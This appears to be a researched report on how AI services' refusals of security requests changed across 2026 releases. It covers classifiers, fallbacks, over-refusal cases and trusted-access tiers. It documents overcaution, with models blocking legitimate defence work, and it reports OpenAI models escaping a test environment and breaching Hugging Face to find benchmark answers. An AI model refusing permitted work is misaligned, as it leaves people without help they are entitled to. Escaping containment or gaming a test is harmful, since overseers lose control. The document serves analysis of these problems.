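# Changes in AI models' refusals of security requests, and how users can detect them

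## How an AI service declines a request for security help

Programmers and security staff use large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, to find software flaws, judge how serious they are and fix them. The companies behind these models restrict this help because much of it would be just as useful to an attacker. The restrictions change over time, and users complain that a model now declines work that an earlier release, or the same model a day before, did. A refusal is a response in which the model declines the requested help, and an over-refusal is a refusal of a request that was legitimate and safe to answer.

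In April 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a security worker asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks (small scripts that the version-control program git runs at fixed moments). Reading configuration options is routine security work, but the worker received an error that read, "This request triggered restrictions on violative cyber content." The worker recounts in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) that the message also included a command for switching to an older Claude model and a link to a form for vetted access, which Anthropic granted a few days later.

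Users of Cursor, a code editor that runs models from several companies, ran into the difference between releases that same month. One had worked on an internal software project with Opus 4.6 for a few weeks, then found that every action on Opus 4.7 was blocked. Another, who was building a work scheduler for an assembly line, got the error after typing "hello!". Cursor's staff replied in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* that Opus 4.7 had stricter cyber safeguards than 4.6, so a prompt that used to work could now fail, and that the filter checked the whole chat and the codebase. One user disagreed and blamed Cursor's own software, because the errors came when the agent tried to ask a question or open a file.

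### Why security requests are dual-use

A request is dual-use when its answer could serve both defence and attack. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks built on known flaws, separates three kinds of help and illustrates them with a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP. An analysis explains the flaw. In this example, one PHP function handles errors badly, so a program can write data outside the memory reserved for it. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. Here it is an input that crashes PHP under a memory-checking tool, and it gives an attacker little beyond the crash. An exploit turns the flaw into an attack. Here it opens a remote shell, which lets the attacker run commands on someone else's server.

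Proofs of concept cause most of the difficulty, because maintainers want them to confirm that a reported flaw is real and attackers want them as a starting point for an exploit. Some are much closer to a finished exploit than others. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts grade each proof of concept from 1 (it shows only that the flawed code is reachable) to 4 (it is already an attack, or trivially close to one). They then had two models write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. Having a grade 4 proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. At grade 3, the gain was smaller for DeepSeek (14 to 17 of 24) and larger for MiMo (11 to 18).

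The researchers separated safe requests from risky ones mainly at the boundary between grades 2 and 3. Any two of their experts gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time, and more than one time in six they put a request on opposite sides of that boundary. If specialists with the code and a written rubric disagree this often, an automatic filter will make some decisions that a competent user finds absurd.

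The wording of a request reveals little about whether the user means harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) builds up one request in four stages: a scan of a private codebase for syntax errors, a scan for common security vulnerabilities, a scan plus an exploit for whatever it finds, and an instruction to find live targets on the internet and run the exploit against them. The same request for a vulnerability scan might come from an owner auditing the code or from someone starting a break-in. A stated purpose doesn't settle the matter, since anyone can state one. Three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different preamble. The paper concludes that a refusal policy should rest on the technical content of the request.

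Anthropic puts more weight on who is asking. In describing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, it sorts security work into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system) is high-risk dual use, and Anthropic says its legitimacy depends on who does it and with whose permission. A filter cannot reliably check either of these from the text alone.

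### Where a request can stop

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives credential theft as an example of what the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to refuse. The model writes the refusal in the conversation in its own words, with no standard phrasing. In the CyberDualEval tests, Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 stops on seven closed models (models whose files the developer does not publish). Only 28 came from the model, and the rest came from the provider's filters. The model's share is low partly because a filter that acts first leaves the model no chance to decline.

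The filter is usually a safety classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags those that look dangerous. When it flags one, software that calls Claude directly receives an ordinary response that has no text but includes a category ("cyber") and an explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives this example of an explanation: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The classifier may stop the model before it has written anything or halfway through an answer, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial answer. Anthropic also warns that harmless security work can trigger the classifier.

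Material that the user never typed can also trigger a refusal. On Opus 5 and 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. If the filter on Opus 4.7 worked the same way, as Cursor's staff described, the project sent with the "hello!" would explain why it was declined.

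Stops also come at different points in a task. In the CyberDualEval tests, GPT-6 Astra stopped at once in 863 of 865 cases, whereas Opus 4.8 got through an average of about 247,000 tokens (fragments of words) before stopping. To the user, a late stop looks as if the assistant has changed its mind. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a late stop from November, in which Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that had a one-line fix, and the safeguards stopped it during the fix. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 counts repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, so this looks like a false alarm, though the post does not reproduce the session and something else in it may have triggered a classifier.

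In a fallback, the service passes a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model instead of stopping it. Requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 when they look like exploit writing, penetration testing or a search for flaws in compiled programs. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. In Anthropic's apps, the older model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation. If the user switches back, the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger another fallback.

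Users who complain do not always distinguish a fallback from a refusal. When Fable 5 came out, Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that users who asked it to audit smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and often control money) were redirected to Opus 4.8. One company head said that Fable 5 "outright refuses" such audits, which fairly describes what the new model did for him but omits that the service sends such requests to an older model. OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, with GPT-5.2 as the fallback. At first, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice of the switch, so for a short time users of other versions could get the weaker model without an on-screen message, although logs of direct calls recorded the switch.

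Some limits apply to a whole account. According to OpenAI's help pages for GPT-5.6, if an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, everything it sends to certain models can temporarily face extra checks, even if it has nothing to do with security. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also lead to these checks in ChatGPT under the same account. The user may see "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", or, if an answer fails the check, "This content can't be shown". Trusted-access programmes can loosen the limits on security work for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the customer's administrator assigns this access by workspace or role on some plans, so two colleagues at one company can get different answers to the same question.

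The messages do not reliably show which layer declined a request. Software receives the same signal, "refusal", whether a classifier blocked the request or the model refused it, and Anthropic directs developers to the category field to learn which classifier acted. Anthropic does not keep the wording of the accompanying explanation stable, so new wording on the screen is not evidence of a new limit. For the same "cyber" category, AWS, Amazon's cloud service, documents the sentence about "violative cyber content" that the security worker saw in April.

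### Four outcomes

Comparing releases requires consistent names for the possible outcomes of a request. Compliance means the model gives the help requested. A partial answer is useful but withholds some of the operational detail. A refusal means the model itself declines, while a provider block means the company's filtering system stops the request and the model writes no answer. A fallback is a provider block on the model the user chose, followed by any of these outcomes from a replacement model. Saebo and colleagues count a fallback against the model the user chose, which is the right choice for finding out what a particular release will do.

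Counting only refusals and full answers can miss partial answers. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology prompts, records them separately. On its dual-use prompts, DeepSeek R1 never refused outright but gave 85 partial answers, so its refusal rate alone would make it look wholly permissive. Of 540 partial answers from models with this pattern, only 32.4% were labeled with a safety concern. The rest may be incomplete because the model lacked the knowledge or misread the question.

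A provider's block can come after the model has already helped. Saebo and colleagues found 12 runs that ended in a stop but had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the agent's workspace. Some limits are not visible to the user. Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without notifying the user, on requests about building advanced AI models, but agreed to make the limit visible after an outcry (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, June 2026). That limit did not concern security work, but a similar hidden limit on security requests would look to a user like ordinary poor performance.

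### What "the same model" can mean

A release is a model version offered under its own name or number, such as Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. A snapshot is a dated, fixed copy. Anthropic's developer documentation uses both a general name, "claude-sonnet-4-5", and a snapshot name, "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", whose last eight digits are a date. A general name may point to different snapshots over time, so a program that uses one can change models without any change to its code.

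A snapshot fixes the model, but the classifiers, the account's standing and the harness (the software that runs a model as an agent, with its instructions, tools and limits) can all change under the same model name. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, and on 7 April it reversed the change after complaints. Users saw the names Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 throughout, and programs that called the models directly were unaffected. The complaints were about the quality of the work, not refusals, but they show that a model can behave differently in different products under the same name. Fallback also depends on the product. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns the feature off, but when a program calls Opus 5.5 directly, the response just stops unless the developer has set up a fallback.

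A refusal can also depend on the session, meaning one conversation or agent run with everything said in it so far. The model and the classifiers may process the whole session, so the same question can get a different response at the start of a new chat than at the end of a long one about stolen passwords. One Cursor user, writing about the April blocks, reported many that day and none the day before. A retuned classifier could explain the change, but so could a longer session, a different file in the project, or chance.

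Reports of this kind support three competing views. The first is that new releases help security workers less than the releases they replace. The second is the developers' view that they tighten and loosen limits for good reasons, as models become more capable and filters more precise. The third is that users often mistake random variation for a change in the model, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time.

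## The case that newer releases help security workers less

Users who make this case say that a task in their existing work went through one week and was refused the next, although the person, the project and the purpose had not changed. Many of these users add that the limits affect the wrong people, because a serious attacker can run an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on private hardware, where no company filters the requests. If both claims are right, each new release reduces the help defenders get and has very little effect on attackers.

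Testing the first claim requires trying the same request on both the old and new releases. Few of the public reports from 2026 include that comparison. Some describe a failure after similar work had succeeded, and many describe only a failure.

### The April blocks and Opus 4.7

The April 2026 complaints began before Opus 4.7 came out. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 6 April that Claude Code had started to block exploit development and vulnerability analysis that had worked days earlier. Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time. Other researchers found that even a simple follow-up message failed if something earlier in the conversation had triggered the filter, so they had to start over, which one of them called "absolutely obnoxious". A bug report filed on 5 April described agents that failed when they came across security-related content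 in a codebase.

Becker's report is better evidence than most because a resumed session includes its earlier contents. If the filter accepted those contents one week and rejected them the next, the filter probably changed, and chance is an unlikely explanation when several sessions failed together. Anthropic also said on its help page that it was rolling out new cyber protections, which might flag some legitimate work. So users were right that something had changed in early April, but no new model was involved.

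Becker also argued that the blocks don't stop the attackers they are meant to stop. He said that real attackers host their own models, and that nobody sophisticated would waste a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) by asking Anthropic's public service to write the exploit. This is plausible for a skilled attacker with a valuable secret, but much less so for a novice, who has no secret to protect and needs the help more.

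Opus 4.7 arrived later that month. Anthropic presented it as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, so people had good reason to move their projects to it. The Cursor user whose project had run on 4.6 but not on 4.7 came close to comparing the two releases directly. At first the user could not switch back to 4.6 either, which turned out to be their own mistake, but they did not mention in their follow-up post whether the blocked requests then worked on 4.6. If the requests did work, the new release was the likely cause of the blocks; if not, a filter change affecting both models was more likely.

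Cursor's staff said that 4.7 had stricter safeguards, which partly fills this gap. They see errors from many customers, so they are better placed than any single user to judge this, but they also had an interest in blaming Anthropic.

Other posts in *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* are harder to interpret:

- One user reported blocks on changing a setting from true to false, and wrote that the error was becoming more frequent even for the exact same prompt. Asked whether the problem stopped them from using Cursor, they answered "Sometimes". Some attempts evidently succeeded, so this is a report about frequency within one release. The user also gave the model's name as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)", which leaves some doubt about which model was running.
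- Another user kept getting blocked on the message "Go ahead.", which approved a plan that Opus 4.7 had itself proposed. This user decided that the block had been reasonable, because the project included a prompt designed to bias a system and the user had explained its purpose badly. In a later post the same user still thought the guardrails felt "off".
- A third post, which gave the expected behaviour as "oh ffs", reported that every interaction with Opus 4.7 failed. The same text appears in a second thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, so anyone counting posts across the forum would count it twice.

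The best-known figure from this period comes from The Register, which on 23 April counted complaints about wrongful blocks in the public code repository where Claude Code users report bugs. There were two or three a month in mid-2025 and already more than 30 in April. One came from Golden Richard, a professor of computer security, after Claude refused to edit material for his textbook. According to SC Media's summary of the article, *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, other users reported blocks on prompts in Russian, on computational structural biology and on material for a cybersecurity lab. Some already had Anthropic's approval for security work but found that it had no effect when they called the model directly.

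The textbook edit and the lab material are clear examples of over-refusal, but neither includes a comparison with an earlier release that did the same job. The complaint count does show a change over time, but the timing doesn't fit Opus 4.7 well as the cause, because complaints had been climbing since October 2025 and the April blocks began before the model was available. More people using Claude Code would also have produced more complaints. The approved users who were still blocked probably ran into a fault in how the service applied their exemption, since a deliberate tightening is unlikely to have targeted them.

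Some of the April refusals had nothing to do with the filter. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* reviews that month's refusal reports and finds a recurring pattern. A subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) reads a few files, then stops and politely explains that a system instruction forbids it to augment the code. The post traces this to three sentences that Claude Code inserts whenever it reads a file. Users had reported these cases as regressions, meaning that something had stopped working. They may have been right about that but wrong to blame the model, because the instruction came from the harness. The post mentions hundreds of such reports and The Register about thirty, presumably because they were counting different things.

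### Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

One report on Opus 4.8 compares two releases on the same task, which most of the April complaints don't do. A user found that Opus 4.8 refused to analyse code from a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which players attack systems built for the purpose. The task was harmless, and Opus 4.7, the release just before it, had done it. But the user tried each model only once, so the refusal could be occasional rather than a lasting difference between the releases.

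A team that builds security software made a broader complaint in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum. They wrote that Cursor with Opus 4.8 had become basically unusable because most of their prompts were blocked. This implies that it had worked better before, but the team did not name an earlier release that handled the same prompts. They applied to Anthropic for vetted access and named Cursor as their tool, and Anthropic told them to ask Cursor. Cursor's staff replied that they were still working on it and would offer it to enterprise teams first. A developer that tightens a release for everyone and then loosens it for verified professionals can still leave out those who use the model through another company's product.

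Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a limited public version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it had previously given only to selected organisations. Complaints followed within a day. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, who said that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, of the security startup Tolmo, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded, because the system mistook good engineering practice for security work. Another researcher complained that even asking for a code review triggered Fable's guardrails.

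Suiche suspected from what got flagged that the filter looked for keywords. A more elaborate classifier that was set too cautiously could produce the same results.

The Fable complaints differ from those about Opus 4.7 because flagged requests fell back to Opus 4.8, so security workers could still use a model they already had. Palmiotti and Suiche complained that they didn't benefit from the improvement and that ordinary programming requests kept getting flagged as well. Neither said that they had lost help they used to get from Opus 4.8. These problems matter to someone who pays for the new model, but they don't show that security workers were worse off than in May.

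Suiche was also more forgiving than the headline suggests, calling the strict limits understandable at such an early stage. He said it was better to catch too many people at launch and relax the guardrails later. The developers defend their launch limits in much the same way.

Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon and another security researcher claimed to have jailbroken it, or got past its safeguards. The US Department of Commerce responded with export controls, and Anthropic shut the model off for all users, CyberScoop reported. People were using it again by July, so a complaint about Fable 5 from 10 June and one from late July may concern different safeguards.

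### Refusals in the middle of an incident

The case that drew the most attention came from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into its systems to look for answers to a hacking benchmark. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports roughly 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on the third day. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events and work out which credentials the intruder had touched.

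The team first tried commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that had controlled the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the team's systems.

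The disclosure of 16 July did not name the models that had failed, and four days later Fortune (2026) still described an unnamed model from a leading US company. Hugging Face's longer report of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable (Forlini, 2026). The report also gave a milder account than the first disclosure. It said the models had "refused a large part of that work", which implies that they did some of it, and readers of the first disclosure would not have guessed that.

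This is strong evidence that the limits can obstruct urgent and legitimate defence, but it isn't evidence of a change, because Hugging Face did not report that an earlier Claude model had processed a similar log. The log was also about as hard for a filter to classify as it could be, since it consisted of attack commands.

Hugging Face also made the point about misplaced limits, noting that no usage policy had bound the attacker while guardrails hindered its own investigation. It did not yet know who the attacker was, but the attack turned out to come from a developer's own models in an internal test. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether criminals escape the limits by running open-weight models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before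 an incident.

Soon afterwards, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, had a similar but less dramatic experience when his team asked two coding agents for a security review of OpenWorker, its own open-source agent. According to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026), Claude Code with Fable 5 tried to switch to a less capable model. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks reasonably well, then refused to go further. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

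Ng could think of no security benefit in refusing to help a team find flaws in its own code, since it is better for the team to find them before an adversary does. But OpenWorker's code is public, so a stranger could download it and submit the same request. Ng was also arguing for open models and open harnesses, and the harness he switched to was OpenWorker itself. The refusals were still real, and they came from two companies, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic. He says his team routinely asks agents for security reviews, which suggests that earlier ones had gone better, but he names no older release that completed one.

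In October, OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, reported that models had helped with a security incident and then stopped partway through. For someone responding to an attack, this may be worse than a refusal at the start, because they have to move half-finished work to another tool under time pressure. The change came within a single piece of work, and the attack data that builds up during such a session could explain it without a new release.

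### The same model on different days

Chris Thompson told TechCrunch in July that the limits change from day to day. According to OODA Loop's summary of the article, *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, guardrails hinder legitimate network defenders as well as offensive researchers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems. If Thompson is right, a model's name is a poor guide to what it will do, and comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 misses much of what users experience. But his remark is equally consistent with retuned filters and with a model that gives different answers to similar questions for no reason a user could discover.

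Differences between sessions can easily be mistaken for changes in the model, as an example from outside security shows. Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) describes a fiction writer who asked Claude to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused completely, even after the writer explained the purpose. The writer then repeated the same prompts in a new conversation, and Claude agreed. This suggests a difference between sessions, though the article presents the refusal as part of a decline over recent weeks. If the writer had waited until the next day and tried only once, it would have looked as if Anthropic had loosened the model overnight.

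Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that Jarred Walton, a former writer for the site, was using Opus 5.5 in Claude Code to run checks on software he was developing. The checks involved reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). Claude Code allowed this work until 31 October, when it began to block it. Walton switched to Opus 4.8 and carried on.

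Walton reported that Opus 5.5 did the work before 31 October but not afterwards, which suggests that something changed under the same model name. He also reported that Opus 4.8 did it when Opus 5.5 would not, which suggests a difference between releases. Neither comparison is conclusive, because he did not describe repeated attempts, and switching models may also have changed what was in the session. The timing supports his case, though, because Anthropic was editing Claude Code's instructions for Opus 5.5 that week. On 30 October, Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirmed that the company had added two sentences to steer the model away from recreating specific existing games.

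The confirmed edit concerned copyright, not security. Walton guessed that Anthropic had added a separate rule on reverse engineering, and Tom's Hardware pointed to other refusals reported around the same week. The model may also have applied the sentences about games too broadly, since people who clone a game often start by reverse engineering the original.

Another case in the same article is weaker evidence. An acquaintance of a Tom's Hardware staff member triggered the safeguards by asking Opus 5.5 to reverse engineer a program's product activation, which checks whether the copy is licensed. Someone might have a legitimate reason to do that, but people also do it to crack software, and the person reported no earlier success.

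Walton's fallback was Opus 4.8, which was the more permissive model in that case, but the security team on Cursor's forum had found it close to unusable. These conflicting experiences are a reason not to assume that each release is stricter than the last.

### Releases and rules that offered more help

Reports of models becoming more willing to help with security requests are rare, partly because users don't file bug reports when a request succeeds. Most of the evidence that they have comes from Anthropic's own announcements about access. These show what the company permits and to whom, but not how the models respond to users' requests in practice.

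At the end of April, the same month as the complaints about Opus 4.7, Anthropic opened Claude Security to enterprise customers. The service, which ran on Opus 4.7, scans an organisation's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. Hundreds of organisations had already tried an earlier version. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes Opus 4.7 as among the strongest models available for finding and patching flaws. Large customers were using the model to find vulnerabilities in the same month that one Cursor user couldn't get it to work on a web calculator. The release therefore made less security help available to some users but more to these customers.

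Access to Mythos widened more clearly. In April, Anthropic limited it to a few companies and organisations, and in early June it extended access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries. By the autumn, Mythos 5.1 was part of the Cyber Verification Program, the company's trusted-access programme. On a later version of its help page, Anthropic also lists Mythos 5.2 and invites applications for a tier called Defense Access from individuals, including independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who earn rewards for reporting flaws).

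For someone who passes the vetting, this is a substantial loosening between June and December 2026, because they get a stronger model with fewer interruptions. But Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* puts ransomware development and mass data theft in a prohibited category, which users cannot get adjusted through the application form.

It is harder to tell whether unvetted users gained anything. Anthropic wrote on the help page from around October that everyone could still use its generally available models for secure code review, threat modelling (working out how an attacker might approach a system), patching known issues, sorting through security alerts and finding vulnerabilities in their own source code. It added that malware analysis and exploit validation might trigger the classifiers. This wording permits a review like Ng's, as well as the code review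 that one researcher could not get from Fable 5 in June. But "still" implies that these uses were already available, and none of the users refused in the summer has published a second attempt on a later release.

The later version of the page lists fewer everyday tasks that need no special access. It includes reviewing code, patching known issues and sorting through alerts, but no longer mentions threat modelling or finding flaws in one's own code. The change could reflect a stricter policy or just an edit for length.

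## The developers' case for stricter and changing limits

OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced tighter limits on security work when launching some models, and both have admitted that the limits block some harmless requests. They argue that weaker limits would be worse, because each new model can do more with the same request.

A weak model asked to attack a piece of software will probably fail, while a stronger one may produce a working attack. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the added danger uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that an attacker could not have found elsewhere, for example with a search engine. Uplift depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. On the company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, getting a model to reveal the flaw before any other tool could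 find it would have been serious. Doing so today scores zero, because every scanner detects it. By this reasoning, a developer should be strictest with a model that is ahead of all others and relax its limits as the others catch up.

Attackers can also pose as defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) cites the difficulty of telling them apart as a reason to consider who is asking. Linder and colleagues point to GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the attackers split their operation into small requests that each looked harmless.

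The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily the company can correct them. It can loosen an overly strict filter a month later, after users have lost some time, but if a filter is too loose, an attacker may obtain working exploits, and withdrawing the model won't undo that. For Fable 5, the alternative to a strict filter was a later release. Anthropic says it accepted overly broad safeguards so that everyone could have the model's other abilities sooner.

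### From capability tests to limits

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

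OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases the decision on three tests. In professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It showed the clearest gain in breaking into simulated networks from start to finish, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. In outside tests by Irregular, a security lab, the new model did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%), and it solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios.

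OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but was taking precautions because it could not rule this out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, left out that qualification and called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Users who ran into the new limits that month were facing restrictions that OpenAI had tightened over a danger it suspected but had not demonstrated.

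Much of the tightening took place outside the model. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, like GPT-5.2-Codex, to be as helpful as possible on dual-use topics and to refuse harmful actions. It also monitored prompts, tool calls and outputs, issued strikes against accounts, and rerouted some risky traffic to a weaker model. People who often did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep access to the model's full capabilities.

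Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.7 in April is harder to defend on capability alone. The model was less capable at security work than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing its cyber skills further during training. Anthropic still released it with automatic blocks on prohibited and high-risk uses, because it wanted to test the filters on a weaker model before relying on them for a stronger one. There is a good argument for this order, since false alarms show up in real traffic and a missed attack does less damage on a weaker model. But customers lost work in April largely so that Anthropic could release a different model safely.

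That release was Fable 5, in June. Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Readers can infer little from this figure about how often security workers were affected, because it covers every kind of session and includes the filters for biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers). If one session in 25 involved security, the security filter could trigger in all of them and the total could still be below 5%.

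Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests in an outside partner's tests, even when the testers added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. A filter that blocked every security request would do equally well on those tests.

Some of the false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In its low-risk dual-use category, which includes finding flaws that other models can already find, the company expected to allow many requests but still block "a large fraction".

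Other blocks would be mistakes by Anthropic's own standard. In its July list for Fable 5, Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, and it says blocks on benign uses are probably false alarms. Hugging Face's security team was doing this kind of work that month. Malware reverse engineering is on the same list, yet by October Anthropic was telling people whose malware analysis was blocked to apply for vetted access.

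### The June order and what followed

Fable 5's disappearance three days after launch was a change in availability and is not evidence of how willing the model was to help. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

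Fable 5 returned with stricter limits after the US government ordered access to it suspended. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a widely used model. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

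Judged by uplift, Anthropic had little reason to block the behaviour, but it worked with the government on a new classifier that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. A user who found Fable 5 more restrictive in July than in early June could therefore have been right, even though the model's name had not changed. Anthropic's account suggests that the tighter limits were due more to government pressure than to new evidence of danger.

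The promised loosening came at the start of September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a new policy that allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities. Another part may only undo the July tightening, depending on which version of the old safeguards Anthropic used for comparison. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and finding flaws in compiled programs still went to Opus models.

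There was also commercial pressure to reduce the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that one company founder said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them.

Anthropic loosened these limits on a model with stronger cyber capabilities than any it had released before, so greater capability does not always require stricter limits. A developer can relax limits if its filters become more accurate or rival models have caught up.

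### Trusted access

OpenAI began its trusted-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, partly so that flagged accounts could regain access to the model. In May it launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products, and in August it divided access into Blue and Red tiers (McCann, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*). Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program opened with Opus 4.7 and had a single level until October, when it split into three.

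| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Sorting and checking reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
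| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs government photo identification and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires more evidence. For example, a testing firm might show a recent credit for discovering a published flaw, or an industry accreditation. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic warns that its models and classifiers may still block permitted work after approval at any tier.

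OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much difference vetting can make. In its examples, a user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. With default access, GPT-5.5 either triggers a block or declines and offers defensive help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declines to run the exploit against a live site, but OpenAI also has a variant trained mainly to be more permissive, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which agrees. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate its policy but not how consistently the models follow it.

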